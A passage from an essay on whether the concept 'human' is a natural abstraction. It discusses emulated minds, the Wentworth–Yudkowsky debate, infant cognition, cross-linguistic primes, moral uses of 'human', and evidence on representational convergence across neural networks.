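H(G | M) is about the same. Suppose a physical examination reveals only G and a conversation reveals only M. Each concept then mediates perfectly between the two observations, with a redundancy error of about 0.01 bits. Both are excellent approximate natural latents, and they contain almost the same information. A learner has little reason to distinguish them, and past uses of the word "human" fit both.

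Now suppose that engineers learn to emulate human brains, and 30% of the objects without G come to have M. The calculation becomes

H(M | G) = ½ h(0.002) + ½ h(0.3) ≈ 0.01 + 0.44 = 0.45 bits.

M contains about 0.93 bits in total, so knowing G now removes only about half of the uncertainty about M. The two concepts used to differ on one object and now differ on 151. There are 500 humans according to G and 649 according to M. The 500 organisms have not changed, so even a careful study of them alone would not have revealed the change. Just five emulated minds among the 500 other objects would have raised H(M | G) to 0.05 bits, about five times its original value.

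The result also depends on which objects are in the sample. Adding 99,000 rocks would reduce the 0.45 bits to about 0.016, because nobody is unsure whether a rock has a mind, but the same 151 objects would still be in dispute. A low conditional entropy therefore shows only that two concepts agree on average over a particular collection. The collection can still include many hard cases if easy ones greatly outnumber them.

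Both G and M would still exist after the change, and a good world model could represent each. But neither would be close to a natural latent over the examination and the conversation together, since each could be reliably inferred from only one of them. Combining G and M into one richer latent wouldn't help, because neither observation reveals both.

The separation could also happen before anyone builds an emulation. The probabilities in Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are the agent's own, so the separation depends on what the system expects to observe. If it became confident that emulated minds would soon be common, G and M would separate in its model immediately. A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggested that a realistic agent with two incompatible hypotheses would work out separate latents for each, then assign probabilities to them. Such a system might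 have a single concept of "human" for a future without emulations and two for a future with them.

### When the population changes

A concept is natural relative to a distribution of cases, and technology can change that distribution. Wentworth makes this point about trees. The concept "tree" summarises what existing trees have in common, but people could create new species, drive old ones to extinction or change how common each species is. If many new trees differed from the old ones in a similar way, the old summary would still work for the old trees but would need extra information to cover the new ones. People could then argue about whether the new trees counted, and some might prefer to fit the concept to the new trees, even if that excluded a few old ones. For "human", the equivalent options would be to exclude emulated minds, to broaden the concept to include them, or to redefine it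 around minds and exclude human organisms that have none.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes a similar argument about minivans and pickup trucks, whose clusters would change if manufacturers built enough vehicles of other designs. Wentworth and Lorell stress that someone has to actually build the vehicles, and that an observer can't change the clusters by describing the same data differently. They also give the example of a gas that cools until it freezes. Temperature and pressure are the natural latents over parts of the gas, but the solid's position, orientation and shape replace them when it freezes. Cooling the gas by one degree only changes the value of a latent, whereas freezing it changes which variables are latents. A large population of emulated minds could likewise change which variables are the latents for "human".

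The distribution of cases has changed before. Humans form a clean cluster among living animals partly because Neanderthals and other close relatives died out. Language models are now making the cluster less clean. Until recently, a page of fluent prose on an unfamiliar subject almost certainly had a human author. Text alone is now much weaker evidence of a human author, although faces and genomes are as reliable as before.

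Zack M. Davis discusses such imitations in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). Some harmless butterflies have evolved the wing markings of a poisonous species. A predator that can judge only by markings would see the two species as one compact cluster, but one that could also take toxicity into account would see two. Davis also imagines a park where some of the ducks are realistic robots. Someone who only wants to watch them can call them all ducks without making any prediction errors that matter, but someone who wants to predict what happens to bread fed to them has to distinguish the robots from the real ducks. The shared category works only if the robots match real ducks on every feature that matters for its use.

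This makes one assumption in the example of G and M, that conversation reveals M, look too simple. If some machines talk like people but have quite different minds, conversation will no longer reveal M reliably, and "talks like a human" will be a third candidate concept.

A theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) suggests a way to test a concept before the population changes. If a latent remains approximately natural over a weighted average of several probability distributions no matter how the weights change, it must be approximately natural over each distribution separately. Their example averages several models of share prices, and a latent representing market conditions fails the test if one of the models just produces random numbers.

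For "human", one could combine a model of today's beings with a model of a world full of emulated minds, then vary the weight on the second. G and M both do well when that weight is zero and badly when it is large. The test doesn't require emulations to exist, but someone has to think of them first, and there may be other technologies nobody has thought of.

### Clusters without sharp edges

Defenders of natural abstractions can reply that a cluster doesn't need a sharp edge to be well defined. An emulated mind might then be a borderline case of a good concept, as the whale is for "fish".

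Wentworth and Lorell explain how such a cluster can be objective. A standard clustering algorithm assigns each object to a cluster, re-estimates each cluster's properties from its members, and repeats. This is circular, because a cluster's members and its properties each depend on the other, but the process usually settles on one of a few solutions. A reader objected that people think to compare genomes and barks only because they already know what dogs are like. The reply was that the choice of properties matters little for a good concept, since any wide selection produces nearly the same clusters.

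The argument works well for the original 1,000 objects. Only one is in dispute, and including it lowers the proportion of humans with a human-type mind from 100% to 99.8%. Two systems could classify that object differently and still have almost identical descriptions of the average human.

"Human" meets the conditions much less well once there are 150 emulated minds. If they count as human, the proportion of humans with a human body falls from 100% to 77%. The average human then differs substantially depending on whether they are included, so the centre of the cluster is no longer well defined until we decide where its edge is. An emulated mind also groups with other computer programs if we compare anatomy and genetics, but with people if we compare memory and conversation. The clusters were thought to be objective because any wide selection of properties gave the same ones, and that is no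 longer true.

Treating "human" as a cluster without sharp edges therefore handles rare borderline cases well but large new populations poorly. Even in a rare case, a precise description of the average human wouldn't tell an AI whether the one patient without a mind was human.

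## Is the boundary of "human" set by prediction or by values?

Prediction can determine most of what "human" applies to, but not where the boundary should be once an AI's goals depend on the concept. Distinguishing humans from dogs and furniture helps a system predict the world, but it doesn't settle whether a body without a mind is one of the humans its designers want it to protect. Studies of people fit this division fairly well. Infants pick out human-looking things before they can talk, while adults also use the word in a moral sense that can exclude members of our species.

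### Yudkowsky's argument from poison

Yudkowsky made the case for values in 2008, starting with the word "poison". A substance is a fatal poison if it kills a human who takes it, so you can't see what hemlock and cyanide have in common by examining the substances alone. The category is still a good one, because anyone who can tell living humans from dead ones can find out by experiment what belongs in it.

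He then compares two poisons. One destroys a kidney, and we call it dangerous but not fatal because people can live with a single kidney. The other destroys nearly all of the brain but spares the part that controls breathing, so the body survives as long as a hospital feeds it. Yudkowsky expects us to call this second poison fatal, although both poisons destroy an organ and leave a breathing body. He thinks we draw this line because we care far more about brains than about kidneys, and we want a word for the outcomes most worth avoiding. He calls a category *unnatural* if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it.

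This step is weaker than it looks, because even a system with no interest in human welfare would have a reason to distinguish losing a brain from losing a kidney. Someone who loses a brain will never again speak, plan or recognise a friend, while someone who loses a kidney behaves much as before.

The argument also works with less extreme damage, and Yudkowsky's real-life example is Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped in 1990. Her husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. Experiments could establish facts such as what a DNA test would show or whether she could solve a mathematical problem, but they couldn't show whether she was still a person unless people first agreed which of these facts mattered. Yudkowsky criticises both those who said she was simply a person because she had human DNA and those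 who said she simply wasn't one because her cortex had wasted away. Each side presented a moral conclusion as if it were a test result. He would still want to see a scan of her brain, but the scan alone wouldn't settle whether she was a person.

The same problem can affect a category as ordinary as "paperclip". Most people want paperclips only for holding paper together, so they can test a strange object by trying it on some paper. Suppose instead that an AI values paperclips for their own sake. Its designers train it on paperclips and near misses such as staples, and it classifies every test object correctly. Later it thinks of molecule-sized paperclips, which the designers never considered and would have rejected. No experiment on the tiny objects could reveal that the designers would have rejected them.

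One reader explained that people who use a category only for prediction can replace it with a better one when the world changes. But someone who has given an AI a goal needs the AI to have understood the whole concept, including how it applies to things that didn't exist when the goal was given.

### From "person" to "human"

Most of this argument concerns who is a person or who is alive, and only part of it applies to "human". Yudkowsky asks whether it is murder to shoot a chimpanzee that threatens nobody. That is a hard question about persons, but nobody thinks the chimpanzee is human. Schiavo's genome was still human after her injury. His argument therefore applies much more strongly to having a human-type mind than to being an organism of human descent.

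Even so, biology doesn't fully settle what counts as human. A DNA test gives the same result for a patient, a corpse, a fertilised egg and a dish of cultured cells. Requiring a living organism rules out the corpse and the dish, but then someone has to decide what counts as living, which is the problem the second poison raised. People who agree on every fact of embryology still disagree about whether the fertilised egg is a human.

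What "human" means in an instruction also depends on the instruction's purpose. If designers tell an AI to protect humans because they value human minds, they are using "human" to mean something close to "person". One reader of Yudkowsky's argument similarly noted that a poison that kills a biological body would not affect an emulated mind running in a robot. The reader therefore doubted that "human" was well defined for such a future, unless we say that emulations are people but no longer human.

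A third possibility is that nothing has yet set the boundary. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for this in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He imagined meeting a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only a hand's span tall, and asked whether we should call it a man. Nobody has a rule for this case because nobody has needed one. Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already apply it inconsistently to piles of sand, and a more precise rule could fix that. People may so far have applied a word with open texture consistently, but no definition can anticipate every case that might turn up.

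Open texture doesn't depend on values. Biologists might classify the tiny man by his ancestry, without any moral purpose. But if an AI has been told to protect humans, the man's safety depends on whether he counts as one, and whoever decides that would have reason to consider more than his ancestry.

### How far apart Yudkowsky and Wentworth are

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth gave this view a probability of 10 to 20%. In his comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky takes a milder position and sorts concepts by how much they depend on the mind that uses them.

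He expects some agreement between people and AI systems on concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts tied to actions and to what one can do with things, and the least on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on facts about the thinker. His example is the concept "easy to understand", which an AI that doesn't experience effort might lack. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He considers human values and *corrigibility* (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

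The place of "human" on this scale depends on how the word is used. It belongs near "electron" when it names a kind of organism, but much closer to human values when it means those whose interests count. One reply in the discussion listed "marriage", along with "apple" and "gluon", as a concept that isn't reflective. Another reader disagreed, because whether a couple is married can depend on how much weight someone gives to religion, law and custom. After a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say that the couple had never been married. "Human" is similar, since nearly everyone agrees on ordinary cases and the hard ones depend on which criterion a person puts first.

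Wentworth replied about a year and a half later and conceded that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do. But he thought it might still need the concept to predict people, and that researchers could use it there, provided they didn't expect the AI to care about it. He added that his first uses for a powerful AI would be in science and engineering, which should need few reflective concepts. One of his examples was running uploaded humans, which may well be an engineering task but would also create beings to which "human" is hard to apply.

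He also suggested that corrigibility might not be reflective after all. Yudkowsky describes it by asking how an AI would want an assistant AI to behave if it knew it might make mistakes in building that assistant. That description is reflective, but the same behaviour might have a simpler one. The same could be true of "human". A designer might define humans as whatever beings people would accept as human after careful thought. Those beings might share some ordinary property, such as a certain kind of brain, though nobody knows whether such a property exists. If it does, an AI could learn the boundary through prediction, even though the designer used people's values to set it.

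Yudkowsky and Wentworth agree on more than one would expect from the 10 to 20% figure. Yudkowsky guessed that they mainly disagreed about whether current training methods can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect they can either, and that he mostly pins his hopes on other methods.

One commenter thought the worry about alien concepts was self-defeating. They argued that an AI that couldn't understand what people want couldn't understand their physics books either, so it would have to rebuild science from scratch, which might take decades. This is a reasonable objection to Yudkowsky's 2022 statement, but it is weaker against the later one, under which an AI could share our concept of an electron without sharing our concept of a person.

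### Learning where people draw the line

A stronger reply to Yudkowsky accepts that the boundary depends on human values but holds that a good predictor will learn it anyway, because where people draw the boundary is a fact about the world. Human values and human behaviour both depend on what goes on inside people, so, as one commenter on Wentworth's post argued, a system that predicts people efficiently should represent their values more or less explicitly. To predict how the judges in the Schiavo case would rule, for instance, a system would need to know which facts they thought relevant to her status.

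The commenter thought this might apply even to values that people can't state clearly. Knowing the right answer to a math problem helps you predict the mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, a system might predict a muddled argument about embryos better if it knew what the speakers were trying to say. Another commenter doubted that there is always a right answer. What people say they value often differs from what their choices suggest, and perhaps neither extends consistently to situations unlike any they have faced.

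Even if there is an answer, an AI can know it without adopting it. An anthropologist can predict which animals a community will refuse to eat and still eat them at home. The commenter who made the argument from prediction agreed. They saw little reason to expect an AI's own values to resemble its model of ours, but thought the model could give researchers a useful starting point if they learned how to set an AI's goals.

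Designers might try to solve this by telling the AI to use the word as people do. Another participant discussed a similar instruction, to improve a company in a way that people would accept. Wentworth, partly playing devil's advocate, objected that the AI might have its own idea of what "company" and "accept" mean. The participant answered that the AI could predict whether people would consider something part of the company, and use that prediction.

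Another commenter said this would go wrong when no person is there to approve or object. When someone is there, the system is predicting a real event, so its predictions can turn out to be wrong. Otherwise it has to estimate what a person *would* say, and the answer depends entirely on its internal model of a person. That model might match real people in every situation its designers could check and still differ from them elsewhere.

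"Human" poses an extra problem that "company" doesn't. If the AI settles hard cases by asking humans, it first has to know who is human. A population of emulated minds would probably say that they are human, but their answer counts only if they are. Yudkowsky hinted at this in 2008, when he considered telling the paperclip AI to ask its designer what a paperclip is and remarked that "ask" and "me" need definitions too. One reader illustrated the problem with a story in which a designer identifies himself to an AI by his DNA sequence, rough brain scans and recordings of his life. The AI then meets another machine that is simulating vast numbers of beings who fit this description but whose deepest wish is to see pebbles sorted into correct heaps. The first AI concludes that its designer wants pebbles sorted and starts sorting them.

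### What infants treat as human

These arguments assume that people's concept of "human" has some predictive core. If it does, that core should appear early in life, before anyone has taught a child who deserves moral concern.

Psychologists can test this by showing infants two objects that come out from behind a screen one at a time, never together. They then remove the screen to reveal one object or two. Infants who have worked out that there were two should be surprised to see only one, and look longer. Fei Xu and Susan Carey found in 1996 that ten-month-olds fail this test even with objects as different as a toy duck and a toy truck.

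Bonatti and colleagues (2002), in *The Human First Hypothesis*, found an exception. Ten-month-olds could tell that there were two objects when one looked human and the other did not, even if the other looked like a dog. They failed when both looked human but differed in other ways. The researchers concluded that "human" is one of the first concepts infants use to decide how many things there are.

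But infants seem to use a rather different concept from adults. In *What Face Inversion Does to Infants' Counting Abilities* (2005), Bonatti, Frot and Mehler repeated the test with pairs of puppets. Infants of ten and twelve months failed to count two puppets with different upright faces, but succeeded if one head was upside down. In preliminary trials they had looked longer at two puppets than at one, by an average of 0.42 on a logarithmic scale. After they saw one upright and one inverted head, this preference shrank to 0.09, which suggests that finding a single puppet surprised them. With two upright heads it shrank only to 0.25. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers analysed 72 of the 176 infants they tested and the key comparison was only modestly significant (p = 0.039). They also allowed that infants might look longer without counting anything, if a brain area that responds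 to faces remained ready to respond to one that had not reappeared.

A memory experiment with younger infants supports the same conclusion. Kibbe and Leslie (2019), in *Conceptually Rich, Perceptually Sparse Object Representations*, showed 24 six-month-olds a doll's head and a striped ball, hid them one after the other behind separate screens, and then lifted the screen hiding the first object. Infants of this age usually forget the first object's shape. Here, those who saw that the doll and ball had changed places looked for an average of about 7.0 seconds, while those who saw the original object looked for 4.9. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on another 24 infants with the doll's head upside down. The upside-down head still looked nothing like the ball, so the infants in the first experiment had apparently remembered the kind of object, not its appearance.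 Across all the trials, though, the data in that experiment were only about 2.3 times as likely if infants remembered the object as if they did not.

Pickron and Cheries (2019), in *Infants' Individuation of Faces by Gender*, suspected that infants might have ignored differences between dolls because the dolls didn't look real. They used photographs instead, and measured how long infants searched inside a box for a second face. Both the 38 twelve-month-olds and the 33 two-year-olds treated a human face and a face with its features replaced by shapes as two things, but only the two-year-olds did the same for a man's face and a woman's face. This is good evidence that children distinguish humans from other things before they divide humans into kinds.

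A six-month-old seems to count a doll's head as human until someone turns it upside down. This rule is probably useful for a baby, who rarely meets realistic dolls and mostly sees faces the right way up. But the rule doesn't depend on descent or on having a mind, so babies and adults draw quite different boundaries around "human" even though they agree about nearly every object in a nursery. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that prediction gives everyone the adult boundary.

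### A word for "people" in every language

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard claim that all languages have a word for humans, which would suggest that the concept doesn't depend on the values of any particular culture. Their theory, the *natural semantic metalanguage*, holds that some meanings, called *semantic primes*, can't be explained in simpler words without circularity. They expect every language to have a way of expressing each of them. Goddard's *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages* (2002) lists about 60, including PEOPLE. Wierzbicka's *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later* (2021) puts the total at 65, unchanged since 2014.

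The first large test, published in 1994, covered 39 proposed primes in 16 languages, of which only French was European. The others included Samoan, Thai, Ewe and several languages of Australia and New Guinea. According to Goddard, nearly all the primes had identifiable words in nearly all the languages. His *Lexico-semantic universals* (2001) places "people" among at least 40 relatively secure candidates. This test is hard to pass, since even ordinary English words like "go", "water" and "eat" have no exact equivalents in some languages. Goddard concedes that linguists have studied too few languages well enough to be certain about any word.

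Critics argue that the test is too easy to pass. In *Meaning and universal grammar*, the linguist George van Driem (2004) objected to two allowances in the theory. A word with several meanings needs to match the prime in only one of them (polysemy), and several words can jointly express one prime, as "I" and "me" do in English (allolexy). Van Driem asks how the search could fail with both allowances. In *Lexical primitives in Yankunytjatjara*, Goddard (1994) says that all the primes have good candidates in that Australian language "once polysemy and allolexy are taken into account". One Yankunytjatjara word, *kutjupa*, has to serve for both SOMEONE and OTHER.

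This criticism is fair, but van Driem aims it at primes in general and doesn't discuss PEOPLE. His own explanation of the results would also support a modest version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. He thinks the matching words are merely useful translations of each other, and that they exist because all humans have similar bodies and senses and live in societies. Creatures with those things in common would all need to talk about people.

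Neither side has much evidence about borderline cases. Words in two languages can match perfectly in a sentence about people doing bad things, even if the speakers disagree about whether an unborn child or an ancestor's spirit is one of the people. The theory also treats SOMEONE and PEOPLE as separate primes, so neither can be explained through the other. If that is right, ordinary speakers of every language already have something like the distinction between a person and a human.

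### Who counts as a "true human"

Adults' use of the English word "human" gives the clearest evidence that values affect its boundary. In 1993 a mob in the Romanian village of Hadareni killed three Roma. A woman from the mob later told an interviewer that it would have been better to burn more of the people, then said that Gypsies were not really people. Phillips (2022), in *They're Not True Humans*, suggests that she was using a single concept with two independent sets of criteria, one for membership of the species and one for a deep commitment to doing what is morally right.

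Philosophers and psychologists call a concept with two such sets of criteria a *dual character concept*. "Scientist" is a standard example. An employee who runs experiments only for the salary is a scientist in one sense, but many people agree that in a deeper sense he isn't one.

To test whether "human" works this way, Phillips gave 413 people a description of either Jim, a member of our species, or Xanthon, an alien. The character was either a sadistic killer or someone who makes great sacrifices for others. Participants rated how natural two statements sounded, from 1 (very weird) to 7 (very natural). The statement that the character was biologically human but not a true human scored 4.41 for the evil Jim and 3.28 for the evil alien. The reverse statement, that he was not biologically human but was a true human after all, scored 4.71 for the good alien and 3.43 for the good Jim.

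A second experiment, with 412 people, compared a killer who enjoys murder with a frightened teenager who shoots someone during a robbery. Participants agreed much more strongly that the first was not a true human (4.57 against 2.84). Their beliefs about whether the killing came from the killer's true self statistically explained about a quarter of the difference.

Phillips then asked 700 people about versions of Jim who each lacked a single trait. They found it most natural to say that Jim was not a true human when he lacked morals, with a score of 4.03. Lacking emotions came close at 3.83, and a fourth experiment suggested that emotion has a small effect of its own. Lacking intelligence had the least effect of the seven traits, with a score of about 2.75. So this moral sense of "human" differs from Yudkowsky's "person", because someone with very little intelligence fits it much better than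 a clever murderer does.

Even the evil Jim scored only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and participants were judging how a sentence sounded, not whom to protect. The wording also encouraged them to look for a deeper meaning. Other researchers explain cases like Hadareni differently. Some think the perpetrators know that their victims are human and are merely insulting them, while the philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks they hold two contradictory beliefs. The experiments don't rule out either explanation for real atrocities, but they do show that English speakers understand a use of "human" whose boundary depends on moral judgement.

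People who don't want to do harm also use the word this way. In a later paper, Phillips mentions T-shirts for vegans with the slogan "Real humans don't kill non-humans". A system that learns from human writing will encounter both the moral and the biological sense, and will need both to predict what people say. But few designers would want the moral sense in an instruction to protect humans, because it would withdraw protection from anyone the AI judged to be evil enough. They would have a good moral reason to choose the biological sense here.

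## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

Separately trained networks agree well above chance about which things are similar. They agree much less about how similar those things are, and the individual features researchers extract from them often change from one extraction to the next. These results moderately support the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for common cases. But nearly all of these networks learned from text and pictures that people produced, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their training data were independent.

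### Comparing networks by their neighbours

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. This list is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar representations within each network. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the five-hundredth number in one network has no particular connection with the five-hundredth in the other.

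In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text. They suggested that the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that a single set of ideal forms lies behind appearances. The hypothesis resembles the convergence claim that McDougall listed, but it is about patterns of activity that researchers can measure.

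Their main evidence came from *neighbour overlap*. Suppose an image network sees m photographs and a language network reads their captions. For each photograph i, list the k other photographs that the image network represents most similarly, and call this list N_A(i). Make the same list for the captions and call it N_B(i). The neighbour overlap is the average share of items that the two lists have in common:

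overlap = (1/mk) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|.

If a beach photograph and its caption have four of their ten nearest neighbours in common, that item scores 0.4. Two unrelated networks would average k/(m − 1) for k neighbours among m items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses all the similarities at once. Each network provides a table K of the similarities between every pair of inputs, from which the researcher subtracts the row and column averages. CKA is then

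CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other. CKA is a *global* measure, because distant pairs count as well as close ones. A network that stretched only its longest distances would keep all its neighbours but could get a lower CKA.

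### Real agreement and chance agreement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. A wider network describes each input with more numbers. When the test has few inputs compared with this width, unrelated networks look somewhat similar by chance, and their expected CKA grows with the width. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, the reported score is the highest of 768 comparisons, any of which could be high by chance.

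To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that each photograph had the wrong caption, recalculated the best match, and repeated this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, a raw score s becomes

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. They applied this calibration to 204 pairings of an image network with a language network. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, and afterwards only 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks did not agree about distances, even among close neighbours. Gröger and her or his co-authors therefore proposed a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis, under which networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

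The calibration may overcorrect for chance similarity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the best real match and the best shuffled match can come from different layers, so that chance similarity in one layer counts against real similarity in another. In an invented example, a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold τ of 0.40, and a larger one has 0.60 and 0.55. The raw score rises with model size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

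Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in real model families. They measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image networks. Calibration changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 family, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. For Pythia it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families.

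This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. Two of the model families had only three sizes, too few for a reliable trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before picking the best pair also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which the researchers had not expected, so the choice of layer isn't the whole explanation. Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on technical choices. With a simpler way of scaling the activity in BLOOMZ's middle layers, the trends in both measures became strongly negative.

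*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected to the Aristotelian hypothesis for another reason. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on the size of each similarity. To separate these two differences, the paper used a global measure that ignores distances. It built each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This overlap survived calibration and generally rose with capability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement weakened both locally and globally, and the rise flattened out. The paper concluded that networks converge on relations, both local and global, and much less on distances.

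The strictest requirement was very hard to meet. A shared link has weight exp(−|log r|/t), where r is the ratio of its lengths in the two networks and t sets the tolerance. At the middle setting, t = 0.01, a 1% mismatch reduces a link's weight to 0.37. At the strictest, t = 0.0001, the same mismatch reduces it to almost zero. Disagreement at that setting is unsurprising, since two networks could fail the test while having nearly the same geometry.

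The spanning tree is also less global than it looks. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those that image and language networks shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of networks, but no trend with model size was established. The networks therefore agree somewhat beyond close neighbours, but the tree again mostly measures neighbour overlap.

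A larger test requires finer agreement. A beach photograph's ten nearest neighbours among 256 images may be other beaches, while its ten nearest among 16,384 may be beaches at sunset with a dog. As the test grew from 256 to 16,384 items, the typical overlap between image and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Koepke and colleagues had found a similar drop on larger sets and concluded that the networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the finer comparison, because the overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the test. The overlap expected by chance also falls faster than the measured overlap, which rose from about twice the chance level with 256 items to about 14 times with 16,384.

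The decline was much smaller for networks with more in common. Over the same range, the measured slopes imply a fall of roughly 60% for pairs of image networks and about 4% for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting values. So networks trained on different kinds of data agree mainly on coarse distinctions, but agreement extends to fine ones when the networks share both a design and training data.

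### Agreement before training

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones, the opposite of what one might expect if training leads networks to discover the same concepts. Usama and Chang gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions with random internal values. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher before training, at 0.592 against 0.435.

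Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture. Shuffling the data can't detect this, because two untrained models may respond to the same text in similar ways. For example, both might represent two problems similarly if the problems share many words. A high score that survives calibration therefore doesn't show that the networks learned anything in common. Researchers would also need to compare it with the score for untrained networks of the same design.

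The result is weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than it first appears. The hypothesis predicts that trained networks become more alike as they become more capable, which can be true even if random networks start out alike for a different reason. Shared architecture also doesn't easily explain why image and language networks agree, since a picture and its caption share no words that an untrained network could respond to.

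The low average for trained models may also come mostly from their later layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between trained models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to take in a question similarly but produce their answers differently. Two systems could therefore recognise the same beings as human and still use that recognition differently.

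### The same information, divided differently

Two networks that represent the same items as neighbours may still have different concepts. To look for individual concepts, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activity and ideally responds to one recognisable property.

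In 2026 two groups built dictionaries of features that several language models could share. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) trained a converter for each model that translates its activity into a common code, then trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on that code, with 32 active at a time. One feature responded to number words and another to nationalities. When two models read the same new text, about 24 of each model's 32 active features were the same. The shared features made up about 0.6 of those active in either model, compared with about 0.001 by chance.

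The overlap of 0.6 overstates how far the models agree on their own, because the training rewarded the converters for giving the same text the same code. It also describes only models selected for being easy to align. Kim and colleagues tested nine candidates by fitting a simple linear map from each one to the activity of a Llama model and checking whether the result could identify the right text among 4,096. Four candidates succeeded at least 98% of the time. The researchers excluded the other five, which succeeded less than 5% of the time.

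In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four small language models from different families. It explained 96.6% as much variance as a separate dictionary for each model. One of the four was a Gemma 3 model. A larger Gemma 3 model had failed Kim and colleagues' linear test, which suggests that failing the test doesn't rule out shared features. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached a model from an unrelated laboratory, which did as well as it did with its own dictionary.

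When a feature had a clear description in one model, that description usually fitted the other models too, though only about a sixth of the features had a description clear enough to test. The models were less alike in how they used the features. A score for each feature's effect on the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. As with the converters, training partly rewarded agreement, since each model's features had to help reconstruct the other models' activity.

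Both dictionaries show that several models contain much of the same information and that one set of features can describe it. They don't show that a dictionary trained on one model alone would learn those same features. Separately trained dictionaries often learn different features, even from the same network.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries on one small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting values, or *seeds*. When 64 features could be active at once, about 64% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in both of the others. The share fell to 56% with 128 active features and to 3% with 256. With 256, most features were hardly ever active, but only about 16% of the rest had such matches. Lim and colleagues also cite Paulo and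 Belrose (2025), who found that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

Two dictionaries can both work well yet find different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the network's activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features strictly matched that dictionary's. For a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

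One explanation is that the dictionaries find the same information but divide it differently. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of directions that recur from seed to seed. For example, two dictionaries might capture the same plane but use different axes to describe it.

The gear's rotation speed and temperature raised the same problem. If features were as discrete as Wentworth claims natural concepts are, and sparse autoencoders were reliable, separate dictionaries should contain the same axes. They don't, which counts somewhat against his claim. The autoencoders may instead be failing to isolate discrete concepts that the network does use.

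The stable features are better candidates for natural abstractions. Lim and colleagues found that these features tend to lie close to many others in the dictionary, although they had expected isolated features to be the stable ones. They also found that matched features from different seeds respond to the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every training run has to represent, but this is still a guess.

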